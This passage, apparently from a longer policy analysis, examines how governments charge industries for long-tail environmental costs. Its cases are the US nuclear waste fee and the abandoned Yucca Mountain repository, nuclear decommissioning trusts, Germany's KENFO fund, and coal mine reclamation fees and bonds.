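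The hardest case for the proposal is BP, which was rich enough to pass the $20 billion test and so would have been allowed to drill. BP stood to lose tens of billions of dollars if the liability cap didn't protect it, yet before the blowout it had a long record of safety problems, including a Texas refinery explosion that killed 15 workers. BP may have expected the cap to protect it, in which case removing the cap would have helped. But Viscusi and Zeckhauser themselves describe BP's incentives to get the well right as "fierce".

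## The US nuclear waste fee and the repository that was not built

Every nuclear reactor produces waste, whereas an oil spill may never happen. Operators replace a reactor's uranium fuel after several years of use, and the spent fuel is hot and highly radioactive. It must stay isolated from the environment for up to a million years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). About 99,000 metric tons had piled up by May 2026, nearly all of it at the plants that produced it. Disposal is a long-tail hazard, but it ought to be one of the easier ones to charge for, because the government knows in advance that the cost will arise and which firms will have caused it.

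### The bargain of 1982

In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress made the federal government responsible for disposing of spent fuel and made the users of nuclear electricity pay for it. Under contracts with the Department of Energy (DOE), utilities agreed to pay fees into a Nuclear Waste Fund, and DOE agreed to begin disposing of their spent fuel by January 31, 1998.

The fee was a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity sold, starting in April 1983. Consider a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells everything it generates. Its yearly output is

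1,000,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = 7.884 billion kilowatt-hours,

so it owes about $7.9 million a year. The whole industry paid roughly $750 million a year. Reactors now add about 2,200 tons of spent fuel a year, so the fee came to about $340,000 a ton.

The fee was a flat levy, since a utility could not lower its rate by getting more electricity out of each ton of fuel. Unlike the companies that paid the Superfund and oil taxes, utilities were paying for their own waste rather than for other firms' pollution, and they had a contract under which they could sue if the government collected the fee but did not remove the fuel.

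Utilities also owed a one-time fee for fuel they had used before April 1983. The Department of Energy (DOE) let them choose among several ways of paying it, and some still haven't paid. DOE's *Nuclear Waste Fund Summary as of December 31, 2025* lists about $2.8 billion outstanding in eight states, including interest, with nearly half of it in Illinois. That money is due only when DOE starts to remove the waste.

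### Thirty years at the same rate

Congress wrote the rate into the act and told the Secretary of Energy to check every year whether it would cover the cost of disposal. If the rate was too high or too low, the Secretary was supposed to propose a different one to Congress. DOE left the rate alone until 2014, when it acted on a court order. Consumer prices had more than doubled by then, so the fee had lost over half its original value.

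Interest probably made it easier to leave the fee rate unchanged. DOE had spent only part of what utilities paid, and by 2012 the unspent balance was earning about $1.3 billion a year, well above what the fee brought in. With no repository under construction, DOE faced no large bills that would have shown whether the money was enough.

A detailed DOE estimate from 2008 put the cost of disposal at Yucca Mountain, the planned site in Nevada, at about $96 billion in 2007 dollars over more than 100 years. Cawley (2015), in *The Federal Government's Responsibilities and Liabilities Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act*, testimony for the Congressional Budget Office, notes that DOE attributed about a fifth of this to waste from nuclear weapons programs, a cost that taxpayers have to cover. That leaves roughly $77 billion for civilian waste. DOE had published no newer estimate when Cawley testified.

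### How Yucca Mountain was chosen and abandoned

The 1982 act set up a scientific process for choosing two disposal sites. In 1987 Congress cut the process short and named Yucca Mountain as the only candidate. In 2002 the Secretary of Energy found the site suitable, and Congress designated it over the host state's disapproval, as the act allowed. DOE applied for a license in 2008, ten years after it was supposed to start taking fuel.

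In 2010 the Obama administration announced that it would abandon the project, citing Nevada's opposition. DOE asked to withdraw the license application and closed the office that ran the program. The administration appointed a commission, which recommended looking for sites whose state and local governments would consent. DOE largely adopted this approach in a strategy that projected a permanent repository by 2048, 50 years behind schedule.

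In 2013 a federal court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to continue the license review with money Congress had already provided. NRC staff concluded that the repository would meet all safety standards, but advised against authorizing construction until DOE had secured the land and water rights. About 300 objections from other parties are still unresolved. In three consecutive budgets, the first Trump administration asked Congress for money to revive the project, and Congress refused each time.

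Yucca Mountain remains the only site the law allows. Even if DOE built the repository there, it could not legally hold all the waste, because reactors had produced more than the act's limit by 2015.

### Why the court stopped the fee

Utilities kept paying the fee after DOE gave up on Yucca Mountain, and they and their state regulators sued. In *Nat'l Assoc. of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Dept. of Energy* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that DOE had not properly evaluated the fee. DOE had used Yucca Mountain's cost to estimate the cost of whatever replaced it and had ignored the interest on the fund. The court left the fee in place and gave DOE six months to redo the evaluation.

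DOE returned with an estimate that, after paying for disposal, the fund would have anything from a $2 trillion deficit to a $4.9 trillion surplus. DOE said that with a range this wide it could not tell whether the fee was too high or too low. In the court's second ruling, *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy*, Silberman (2013) called the range "absolutely useless" for that purpose and compared it to the "razzle dazzle" song in the musical *Chicago*.

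Compound interest over a century can produce a range this wide. For example, $30 billion grows over 100 years to about $217 billion at 2% interest and $3.9 trillion at 5%. Anyone who sets a levy for a cost this far off has to pick an interest rate, and that choice can matter more than the engineering. But the act required the Secretary to make a decision, and Silberman held that the Secretary could not meet that requirement by "concluding" that a conclusion was impossible.

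DOE also had no lawful plan whose cost it could estimate. Its new strategy assumed a repository somewhere other than Yucca Mountain, but the act forbade DOE to consider any other site. DOE complained that the court had put it in a catch-22 by also refusing to let it use Yucca Mountain's costs. Silberman replied that DOE could have used those costs if it had still been pursuing the site.

The government had a better argument that stopping the fee would be unfair to later customers, who might have to pay more. Silberman accepted this but thought it was true of any change in the fee. The government also argued that utilities were already receiving damages for its failure to take the fuel. The court treated that failure as a separate wrong. Stopping the fee compensated nobody, and utilities would still owe the eventual cost of disposal.

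The court ordered the Secretary to propose a fee of zero until DOE complied with the act or Congress enacted another plan. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Denies Rehearing on Nuclear Waste Fee Decision* (2014) reports that the court refused to rehear the case in March 2014. DOE stopped collecting the fee in May.

Had the fee continued at the old rate, utilities would have paid more than $9 billion since its suspension. Earth Track's *Nuclear Waste Fund* calls the suspension "a little break for some free lunch." The suspension is free only if the fund turns out to be large enough, and nobody knows whether it will. If it is too small, raising the fee later will collect nothing from closed reactors, because they no longer sell electricity. About a quarter of the sites that store spent fuel already have no operating reactor.

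### The fund grows while taxpayers pay the damages

The fund has kept growing without the fee. These figures come from the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*:

| | 1983 to September 2025 | Fiscal 2025 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts from utilities | $21.8 billion | $8 million |
| Interest and other investment income | $37.3 billion | $1.95 billion |
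| Federal payments for defense waste | $3.8 billion | $0 |
| Spending on Yucca Mountain and related work | $7.5 billion | $2 million |
| Other program spending | $4.0 billion | $20 million |
| Balance at the end of September 2025 | $51.4 billion | |

The fund holds Treasury securities, and DOE can't spend the balance without an appropriation. The fund now earns more than twice as much in interest each year as the fee once raised, and almost none of the money is spent. DOE records the fees and the interest on them as deferred revenue, meaning payment for a service it has not yet provided.

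The government is paying utilities for the delay. After DOE missed the 1998 deadline, utilities began suing for the cost of storing fuel that DOE should have taken away. Courts have treated the delay as a partial breach, which leaves the contracts in force and lets utilities recover their extra costs after they incur them. Utilities will therefore keep filing new claims until DOE removes the fuel.

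Courts have also held that the damages come from the Judgment Fund rather than the Nuclear Waste Fund. The Judgment Fund is a permanent, taxpayer-financed account that pays claims against the government without a new vote in Congress. It paid utilities $500 million in fiscal 2024 and $1.1 billion in fiscal 2025, according to a House committee memo in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026). The 2025 payment was larger than the industry's typical yearly fee payments.

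By the end of September 2025, settlements and court judgments over the government's failure to take the spent fuel had reached $12.2 billion. The Department of Energy's *FY 2025 DOE Agency Financial Report* (2025) attributes $8.9 billion of that to settlements in 45 suits and $3.3 billion to judgments. Another 16 cases were pending. DOE estimated that the government would eventually owe a further $38.6 billion to $44.3 billion, depending largely on how long reactors keep running. That would bring the total to between $50.8 billion and $56.5 billion, about as much as the Nuclear Waste Fund holds.

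Even this estimate may be too low, because it assumes that Congress will change the law and give DOE enough money to open a temporary storage site. DOE made similarly hopeful assumptions in 2015, when it expected to start taking fuel within ten years and put the total bill at $29 billion. Inflation explains some of the increase since then, but those ten years have also passed without DOE taking the fuel.

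### Did the levy fail?

One reading of this history is that the levy worked but the government failed to build the repository. The fee collected billions of dollars from the people who used the electricity, and the money is still in the fund's account. The House committee's memo says that the Obama administration dropped Yucca Mountain "for policy not technical reasons", while Rampal (2026) blames decades of "failed or neglectful" federal policies.

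The utilities' lawsuit supports a harsher judgment, because their customers paid to have the waste taken away and more than 40 years later DOE has not opened a repository. It is also too early to say that the fee raised enough, since the fund has not yet had to cover the actual cost of disposal.

The repository was not built for political reasons, and a different fee rate would not have changed that. But the levy's design put little financial pressure on the people who could end the delay. Utilities had to keep paying whether or not DOE made progress, until a court intervened 16 years after the deadline. When courts imposed a penalty for the delay, the money came from an account that needs no vote, so Congress did not have to cut DOE's budget or any other program in its annual spending bills to cover it.

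The main fee could have worked like the unpaid one-time fees. A utility that deferred its one-time payment owes the money only when DOE starts removing waste, so DOE has to perform before it gets paid. This arrangement would have given DOE a stronger reason to deliver, but Congress would have had to pay for construction first. A utility could also have gone bankrupt before its payment fell due, which is why such fees are usually charged in advance. Holding the fees in an account outside the government's control until DOE met agreed milestones might have avoided both problems.

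In Finland, the utilities have to get the repository built themselves, whereas American utilities paid the government and waited for it to build one. Posiva, a company owned by the two utilities whose reactors produce the waste, Teollisuuden Voima and Fortum, owns the Finnish repository. Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026) reports that Posiva is responsible for carrying out the project safely and its owners for making sure it has enough money. The state takes responsibility for the fuel only after Posiva has filled and closed the repository, sometime after operations end in the 2120s.

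On October 22, 2026, Finland's government gave Posiva the world's first operating license for a spent fuel repository. Construction had begun 22 years earlier, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). The site has not yet accepted waste for disposal. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that Posiva must first finish its tests and pass an inspection by the nuclear safety regulator, and that it has given no start date.

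Finland's success is weak evidence about the effect of funding alone. The license covers 6,500 tons of fuel, about a fifteenth of what American plants are storing, and the country has only five reactors. Posiva's chief executive partly credited a stable society and predictable conditions. Still, Finland shows that a country can get a repository licensed while leaving the utilities responsible for building and paying for it.

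### A new plan, but no new fee

In January 2026 DOE invited states to host Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses. The campuses would combine several stages of the nuclear fuel business, such as enriching uranium, making fuel and reprocessing used fuel, and could include a place to store or dispose of waste. States may accept waste more readily if an industry comes with it. Twenty-six states applied. DOE chose Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah as finalists in July and signed a preliminary agreement with West Virginia in September.

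None of these states has yet agreed to take the country's spent fuel, though Tennessee's application mentioned areas that might suit a permanent repository. A state's consent would not be enough, because the law still authorizes only Yucca Mountain. Acharya (2026) reports in *Congress welcomes Trump's nuclear waste plan* that the White House will need congressional support. Two bills in the current Congress would require state and local governments to consent before DOE could build a repository.

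Private companies have not succeeded with temporary storage either. The NRC licensed sites in Texas and New Mexico, and in 2025 the Supreme Court overturned a ruling that had canceled the Texas license. But both developers have reportedly decided not to proceed over the states' objections.

DOE's campus plan does not itself restart the fee. DOE wants the campuses to rely mainly on private and state capital, with limited federal support. But if Congress enacted a new disposal plan, the 2013 ruling would allow DOE to charge the fee again once it had properly estimated the cost and found that it needed more money. In 2015 the Congressional Budget Office was unsure whether the fee would return, so its budget projections included $385 million a year, half of the possible revenue. As of the House hearing in September 2026, DOE had not resumed collection.

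## Nuclear decommissioning trusts and the sale of liabilities

A nuclear plant leaves behind spent fuel and a reactor that someone has to decommission, which means dismantling it and removing enough radioactivity for the NRC to end the plant's license. The American fee for spent fuel went into a single government fund, but each owner saves for decommissioning in a separate trust for its own plant. Congress does not control the money in these trusts, and no firm pays for another firm's reactor.

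A decommissioning trust is a form of financial assurance. An owner that keeps its plant clean will pay less to decommission it later, an incentive that a flat levy lacks. At a regulated utility, however, much of the saving probably goes to customers.

### What owners have to save

A federal regulation, the NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, sets a minimum for each reactor. It depends on the reactor's type and its thermal power, which is about three times its electrical output. For a pressurized water reactor, the more common American type, with a thermal power P between 1,200 and 3,400 megawatts, the minimum in millions of 1986 dollars is

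75 + 0.0088P.

A 3,000-megawatt reactor therefore needs $101.4 million, and anything above 3,400 megawatts needs $105 million. Boiling water reactors need more, up to $135 million. Every year the owner must multiply this amount by at least

0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B,

where L, E and B are the costs of labor, energy and waste burial as multiples of their 1986 levels. By the end of 2024, the $105 million had grown to between $416 million and $584 million, depending on the plant, according to the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees*. Consumer prices had not quite tripled in that time. The spent fuel fee had no such adjustment.

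The minimum leaves out the cost of managing spent fuel and of demolishing buildings that aren't radioactive. In 2020 owners estimated that decommissioning their plants would cost more than $85 billion in total, while the formula gave $44 billion, according to Callan's *Nuclear Decommissioning Trusts*. Callan, an investment consultancy, thinks the excluded costs explain most of the difference, because NRC-regulated work is about 60% to 70% of the total. But that share of $85 billion is $51 billion to $60 billion, so the formula still looks somewhat low.

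The owner must keep the money in an account outside its control, with a trustee such as a bank that government examiners supervise. Owners that are not regulated utilities also cannot manage the investments themselves, except by tracking an index. Their trustees must invest prudently and cannot buy the securities of companies that own nuclear plants, and indirect holdings of such companies cannot exceed 10% of the trust. The trustees can buy other stocks. The ban on nuclear stocks makes sense because they would probably fall just when an accident or a weak power market forced plants to close.

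Owners report to the NRC every two years, or every year if the plant is within five years of closing. A regulated utility can pay into its trust gradually, since it can bill its customers for the rest. Other owners must already have enough in the trust, counting future growth, or cover the shortfall with a guarantee, insurance or something equivalent.

### What a distant cost is worth today

The rules let owners count on investment returns of up to 2% a year above inflation, or more if the authority that sets a utility's electricity rates approves. If a plant will cost C to dismantle in n years, and the trust earns a real return r, the owner has to set aside C/(1 + r)ⁿ today. For a cost of $1 billion in 40 years, in today's prices:

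| Real return | Single payment today | Or equal payments each year | Trust after 20 yearly payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $453 million | $16.6 million | $402 million |
| 4% | $208 million | $10.5 million | $313 million |

A plant owner that expects its decommissioning trust to earn 4% a year can set aside $208 million today to cover a $1 billion cost in 40 years. That is less than half of what it would need to set aside if it assumed 2%. If the trust then earns only 2%, it will grow to $460 million, leaving the owner $540 million short, and the owner won't know this for decades.

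The calculation also assumes that the cost of dismantling rises no faster than other prices. If it rises 2% a year faster, a 2% real return only keeps up with that increase, and the owner needs the whole $1 billion today.

### The latest review

The NRC's most recent review found no shortfalls at any of the 94 operating reactors. Their trusts held about $84 billion at the end of 2024, according to Kock's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Reports* (2026). Two years earlier they held about $67 billion. Earlier reviews did find shortfalls. Two reactors at Braidwood and one at Byron, both in Illinois, were below the minimum in 2015 but met it by 2017, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2018).

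A plant can be found to have "no shortfall" even if its trust will hold less than the estimated cost of decommissioning when the plant closes. The trust for Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania is projected to hold $415 million when the plant closes in 2036, but the owner estimates the cost at $921 million. The plant apparently passed because NRC staff also count what a trust earns after closure, and an owner has up to 60 years to finish decommissioning. At 2% a year, $415 million would grow to $921 million in about 40 years.

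New plants depend on future payments instead. Vogtle 4 in Georgia opened in 2024. Its trust held $24 million at the end of that year and is projected to hold over $1 billion by 2063. Investment growth of 2% a year would bring the $24 million to only about $52 million, so nearly all the rest has to come from future contributions.

### When a plant closes early

Early closure stops those contributions. In the 2% example, an owner that closes its plant after 20 years has $402 million toward a decommissioning cost of $1 billion. It can either raise the remaining $598 million or leave the reactor standing for another 46 years while the trust grows.

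Early closure has been a common problem. Thirteen American reactors closed between 2013 and April 2022, all with substantial time left on their licenses or with extensions granted or planned. The Congressional Research Service attributes seven of the closures to competition in electricity markets, three to expensive repairs and three to agreements with state regulators.

The NRC decides case by case how long the owner of such a plant has to make up a shortfall. Once a reactor is in decommissioning, its owner must report every year and provide extra financial assurance if the trust and its expected earnings won't cover the remaining cost. Kock reports that all 23 reactors in decommissioning passed this test and together had about $11.5 billion.

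The NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report Table 2* lists six closed plants where the money available at the end of 2024 was less than the estimated remaining cost. Fermi 1 in Michigan had $3.1 million toward a cost of $27.5 million, and its owner, DTE Energy, guaranteed the difference. At Peach Bottom 1 in Pennsylvania, electricity customers will cover any gap through a charge on their bills. Three Mile Island 1, which its owner now plans to restart, had $633 million toward a cost of $892 million, but its schedule ran to 2081, long enough for 2% growth to close the gap several times over.

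The system has coped with early closures so far, then, mainly by relying on solvent parent companies, captive customers and time.

### Selling a closed plant

Some owners prefer a liability transfer, in which a specialist company takes over the closed plant, its license, its trust and the duty to clean up. The buyer makes money if it can do the work for less than the trust contains. It can move experienced crews from one plant to the next and has a reason to start at once, while a utility might wait decades. It also profits from any work it skips or does badly without the NRC noticing.

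Exelon closed the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey in 2018 and sold it the next year to Holtec, a nuclear equipment and decommissioning company. At the end of 2024 the plant's decommissioning trust had $362 million, and Holtec estimated that the remaining radiological work would cost $162 million and finish in 2029. The site still has other costs, such as looking after the spent fuel, so the difference is not all profit. *Audit NRCs Decommissioning Funds Program* notes that owners need an NRC exemption to spend trust money on anything except radiological decommissioning. The trust for Vermont Yankee, which Entergy sold to NorthStar, had $114 million for $72 million of remaining work.

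Holtec is confident that its trusts will be sufficient and points out that the 2% rule keeps it from assuming high returns. But the owners estimate the remaining costs themselves, and their estimates have tended to be too low. *Assessment of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Decommissioning Trust Fund Oversight* (Nuehring, 2025), a report for the agency's internal watchdog, compared estimated and actual costs in 62 reports on plants in decommissioning. Actual costs were higher in 49. Most of these reports included a reasonable explanation, such as doing some work earlier than planned, but 11 included none, and in seven of those the overrun was at least 25%.

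Nuehring, a partner at the accounting firm Crowe, found that NRC finance staff check whether a trust has enough money but don't review in detail how owners spend it. In 2023 and 2024, NRC inspectors caught Holtec spending trust money on things unrelated to decommissioning at four plants, including $62,000 at Oyster Creek. The total was $266,000, which is small next to trusts worth hundreds of millions. The oversight is less reassuring, because the inspectors came across the spending during routine visits and the NRC rarely used its spot checks of owners' reports.

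If the Oyster Creek trust runs out, the Holtec subsidiaries that hold the license have to pay. They have no electricity customers to bill, and a company that exists to dismantle a closed plant may own little besides the trust, so it could be judgment-proof. Awawda and Wimmers (2024), in *A Scenario-Based Assessment of the German Nuclear Waste Fund*, say it is unsettled who is ultimately liable for American shortfalls and expect that taxpayers will probably pay.

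A company that sells a closed reactor may no longer have any money at stake in its cleanup. In March 2025 GE Hitachi transferred two small closed reactors at Vallecitos, California, to NorthStar. Cash in a trust now pays for the cleanup, and GE got back the surety bonds it had provided. A regulator that approves such a sale exchanges a large company's backing for a fixed sum, so it needs to be fairly sure the sum is enough.

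### Germany's €24 billion settlement

Germany made a much larger deal of this kind in 2017, with the state as the buyer. Its nuclear operators paid €24.1 billion into a new public fund, KENFO, and the federal government took over the duty to store and dispose of their waste. The operators still have to dismantle their own plants, and KENFO does not pay for that work. The €24.1 billion consisted of a base amount of €17.9 billion and a risk surcharge of about 35%, or €6.2 billion. In return for the surcharge, the operators owe nothing more if disposal costs more than expected. KENFO receives no further contributions from the operators or the government, according to Universal Asset Owners' *KENFO's 29% Private Markets Target Faces a €2.8 Billion Liquidity Test*.

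The fund invests the money in stocks, bonds and other assets and reimburses the government for its costs each year. Opinions of its performance differ widely. Börsen-Zeitung's *No reason to be afraid of the capital markets* praises its solid returns and notes that it beat its targets in 2024 and has met all its obligations. *Kenfo fährt Rekordergebnis ein* (Geschwill, 2026) reports that the fund's 2025 result was a record, 65.6% higher than in 2024.

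The economist Heinz-J. Bontrup is much more critical. According to idw's *KENFO-Fonds* (2026), he calculated that the fund earned about €2.37 billion from its investments between 2017 and 2025, with an average return on equity of only 1% a year, and paid out about €5.2 billion. He expects the money to run out before 2099 and thinks the operators paid too little, as he argued before the German parliament in 2016.

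These figures are inconclusive. German accounting rules generally leave out gains on unsold investments, so 1% probably understates the portfolio's growth. A fund that is supposed to spend its capital eventually can also pay out more than it earns. Still, it is a bad sign that the fund is shrinking on paper before Germany has chosen a repository site.

Awawda and Wimmers tested the price more directly. They projected the cost of storage and disposal under seven schedules and calculated how much KENFO would have needed at the end of 2024 if it earned its target return of 3.7% a year. The fund was short in every case. The gap was about €11 billion if Germany chose a site by 2031, as the law envisages, and as much as €31 billion with long delays. The federal company running the search has said the choice will take until between 2046 and 2068. Even the smallest gap is nearly twice the surcharge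 meant to cover this risk.

Much of the result depends on the assumption that nuclear costs rise almost 2% a year faster than inflation. With inflation of about 1.7%, costs would grow at roughly 3.7% a year, the same rate as the fund. KENFO's returns would then only keep pace with costs, so it would need the full cost in today's prices. The underlying cost study dates from 2015 and used the operators' own figures, so the initial cost estimate could easily be wrong as well.

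Awawda and Wimmers assume that the fund's 3.7% target includes inflation, but Net Zero Investor describes it as a return after inflation. If Net Zero Investor is correct, the fund is aiming for about 5.5% a year before adjusting for inflation, almost exactly what it needs if Germany chooses a site on time. The fund would still fall short under most of the later schedules.

Charging in advance protected the government in case some of the companies failed before the bills arrived. But it could have collected early without releasing them from later cost increases, as Switzerland does. Swiss operators pay into funds, and the authorities review the expected costs every five years and adjust the payments. The state pays only if the funds are empty and every operator is bankrupt. In Britain, where operators had no such duty to cover shortfalls, the fund for decommissioning several reactors earned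 too little for years, and the government had to add £10 billion in 2020 and 2021.

Awawda and Wimmers raise the possibility of making Germany's former operators liable again. The companies could object that they paid €6.2 billion to be rid of that risk.

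## Coal mine fees and reclamation bonds

American coal law combines a common fund, like the one for nuclear waste, with separate financial assurance for each site, like the decommissioning trusts. Before the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, no federal law required coal companies to repair the land they mined, and many left open shafts, sinking ground and acidic streams. The act charges a fee on each ton of coal mined today to fund repairs at mines abandoned before 1977. It requires operators of newer mines to restore their own land, a process called reclamation, and to post a bond that pays for the work if they don't.

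The fee cannot make up for a bond that is too small. Mines regulated under the 1977 act are ineligible for the fee money, and no other federal fund exists to finish reclaiming them (Larson 2020, *Reclamation of Coal Mining Operations*).

### The fee per ton

The Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE), part of the Department of the Interior, collects the fee. The rates below come from OSMRE's *Abandoned mine land reclamation* and its *Notice of Reauthorization of Fee Collection Authority* (2021). The last column, from the environmental group Appalachian Voices (2019), shows the original rates adjusted for inflation.

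| Fee per ton | 1977 | 2012–2021 | Since October 2021 | 1977 rate in 2019 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface-mined coal | 35 cents | 28 cents | 22.4 cents | $1.51 |
| Underground coal | 15 cents | 12 cents | 9.6 cents | 65 cents |
| Lignite (low-grade coal) | 10 cents | 8 cents | 6.4 cents | 43 cents |

The fee is a flat levy, capped at 10% of the coal's value, or 2% for lignite. Congress never indexed the rates to inflation and has cut them three times, in 2007, 2012 and 2021. By 2019, yearly receipts were worth less than a quarter of their 1979 peak.

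### Where the fees went

A formula divides the money among states and tribes based on current and historical coal production (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The law reserves half of the fees collected in each state for that state, which sends much of the money to places where companies mine coal now rather than where past mining left damage. Most of the old damage is in the east. Western coal output overtook eastern output only around the turn of the century, and the newer western mines had to follow the 1977 rules from the start.

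GAO's *Shuttered Coal Mines Pose Severe Risks to Health and Safety* puts 2024 coal output at 271 million tons in the western region and 157 million in Appalachia. The western mines would owe up to $61 million a year at the surface rate. Appalachian mines would owe $15 million to $35 million, depending on how much of their coal comes from underground. Wyoming, the largest producer, therefore received large sums although it had few old coal mines to repair. States that had finished repairing their old coal mines could spend the money on other projects.

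Since fiscal 1996, the government has been able to transfer the fund's interest to a health plan for retired members of the United Mine Workers of America and their dependents, and the Treasury adds general revenue. The Congressional Research Service's *The Abandoned Mine Reclamation Fund* (2019) notes that none of the fees go to the miners' plans. But the interest comes from money the government has not yet spent on mines, so repairing mines faster would leave less interest for the health plans and a larger bill for taxpayers.

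The National Mining Association, the industry's main lobby, thinks the program has achieved little. Its *Abandoning Responsible Program Management* (2024) cites a GAO finding that administration took 28% of the $1.3 billion spent from 1985 to 1990. That is a high share, though the figure is more than 30 years old. By September 2017 the program had spent about $3.9 billion on reclaiming old mines, and at least $10.2 billion of work remained.

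### Charging a shrinking industry for its past

Coal output was about 730 million tons in 2016, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), and fell to 512 million in 2024. Between those years, Congress also cut the fee by a fifth. If the mix of mines stayed the same, yearly fee revenue fell by about 44%. Over roughly the same period, the estimated cost of the remaining reclamation work rose to $11.5 billion.

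Even if the surface rate had applied to every ton mined in 2024, the fee would have raised only $115 million. At that pace it would take 100 years to pay for the remaining work, and the industry may not last that long. Output fell by an average of 4.3% a year from 2016 to 2024. If it kept falling at that rate forever, future output would total about 11.5 billion tons, and the current fee would raise at most $2.6 billion. Paying for all the remaining work would take a fee of about $1 a ton, or more if the higher fee reduced coal sales.

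Congress could have collected much more while the industry was large, but it began cutting the rates in 2007, a year before output peaked. The remaining firms can make the same complaint as the chemical manufacturers who pay for Superfund, and there are fewer of them to share the cost.

The 2021 infrastructure law extended the fee to 2034 and added $11.3 billion of general tax revenue for old mines, more than four times the total the fee could raise under the projection above. The law divided the new money according to how much coal each state had mined before the 1977 act, so it goes mainly to states with old mines. Congress has since made cuts, and Tebben (2026), in *Federal funding coming to Ohio for abandoned mine cleanup*, reports that the latest grants are going out at a reduced rate.

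### What a bond has to cover

An operator must post its bond before it starts mining. It gets the bond back as it completes the work, which includes showing that new vegetation has survived for five years, or ten in dry areas. Regulators held about $10.2 billion of bonds in 2017:

| Type of bond | What backs it | Amount held |
|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | A surety company that the operator pays to guarantee the work | $7.8 billion |
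| Collateral bond | Cash, letters of credit, securities or a claim on real estate | $1.2 billion |
| Self-bond | The operator's own finances | $1.2 billion |

The bond should equal what the regulator would have to pay contractors to reclaim the mine if the operator abandoned it when reclamation would cost the most. That can be more than the operator would spend, because the operator already has its machines on site. Kentucky used to leave out the cost of moving equipment to the mine, and Pennsylvania did not base its bonds on the actual size of the pits. In 2010 OSMRE reviewed a sample of permits in 23 states. In 10 of those states, there was at least one mine for which it could not tell whether the bond was adequate.

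Regulators can demand a larger bond when reclamation costs rise, but they may ask too late. One Utah operator stopped mining in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013. The state's regulator recalculated its bond in 2014 and asked for another $195,000, which the operator never paid.

Water pollution is harder to cover. Mining can expose minerals that release acid and metals into streams for many years. Regulators must refuse a permit if they expect a mine to cause long-term water pollution, so the original bond never includes the cost of treating it. If pollution occurs anyway, it may appear late in the mine's life, when the operator can no longer afford a larger bond. Pennsylvania has operators pay into trusts for water treatment. Most of these trusts were fully funded in October 2025, but seven held only $49.3 million against a target of $129 million (Pennsylvania Department of Environmental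 Protection, 2025).

### Self-bonds and the bankruptcies of 2015 and 2016

A self-bond is a mine operator's promise to pay, with no money set aside. An operator with a history of solvency can qualify with an "A" credit rating, a net worth of $10 million, or $20 million of fixed assets in the United States. An operator's total self-bonds cannot exceed 25% of its tangible net worth, but this limit is hard to enforce because state regulators often don't know what the operator has promised in other states.

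A self-bond is even riskier than a decommissioning trust invested in nuclear stocks would be, because it depends entirely on the company whose failure it is supposed to cover.

Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the largest American coal companies, all filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. OSMRE put their self-bonds at about $2 billion. Western Organization of Resource Councils' *Now is the time to end self bonding*, from an environmental coalition, gives $2.3 billion, and Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines' Self-Bonding* (2016) gives $3.6 billion, based on securities filings.

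In 2015 Wyoming ordered one operator to replace a $411 million self-bond, and the operator entered bankruptcy without doing so. The state could have stopped it from mining, but that would have cut off the income the company needed to reclaim the land. Wyoming let it keep mining without a valid bond. In return, the state got a high-priority claim to $61 million, about 15% of the self-bond's value, if the company liquidated. The operator replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the order.

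By October 2017, all three companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to. Taxpayers avoided the cost because the companies reorganized and kept operating. Blackjewel filed for bankruptcy in July 2019, abruptly shut its mines in Wyoming and Appalachia, and did not recover. Another company took over the two large Wyoming mines, but in 2021 a bankruptcy court let Blackjewel abandon Appalachian permits that nobody would take, leaving surety companies and state regulators to deal with the land.

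OSMRE advised states in August 2016 to stop accepting new self-bonds, and a month later said it would rewrite its bonding rules. The Trump administration withdrew the advice in October 2017, and OSMRE had not gone ahead with the new rules by late 2020. GAO recommended that Congress consider banning self-bonds. As of February 2026, Congress had not done so, and GAO found no current bill that would. States can still refuse self-bonds, as Virginia does.

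### Why pool members fail together

Indiana, Kentucky, Maryland, Ohio, Virginia and West Virginia have alternative bonding systems, such as pools. In a typical pool, the operator posts a per-acre bond that may be less than the full cost of reclamation, and pays a fee per ton into a common fund that covers the rest. Maryland requires a full bond and uses its pool only as a backup. West Virginia relied entirely on its alternative system in 2010, according to GAO's *Surface Coal Mining*.

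Suppose a pool has 20 operators, each with a mine that would cost $10 million to reclaim and a bond of $4 million. Each failure costs the pool the remaining $6 million. If each operator has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the pool will average one failure a year. The chance of five or more is about 0.3%, so a reserve of $24 million, enough to cover four failures, looks very safe.

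But the operators all sell coal, so if they lose customers to cheap natural gas, the chance of failure might rise to 30% for every one of them. On average, six would then fail, costing the pool $36 million. The pool's income would fall at the same time, because the survivors would be mining less coal, and raising their fees could push more of them into bankruptcy.

A surety company that insures other industries can spread this risk more widely, but it may still struggle if many coal companies fail at once. Sureties backed about three quarters of the bonds in 2017. IEEFA, a research institute that studies energy finance, argues that regulators should examine the finances of sureties as well as coal operators.

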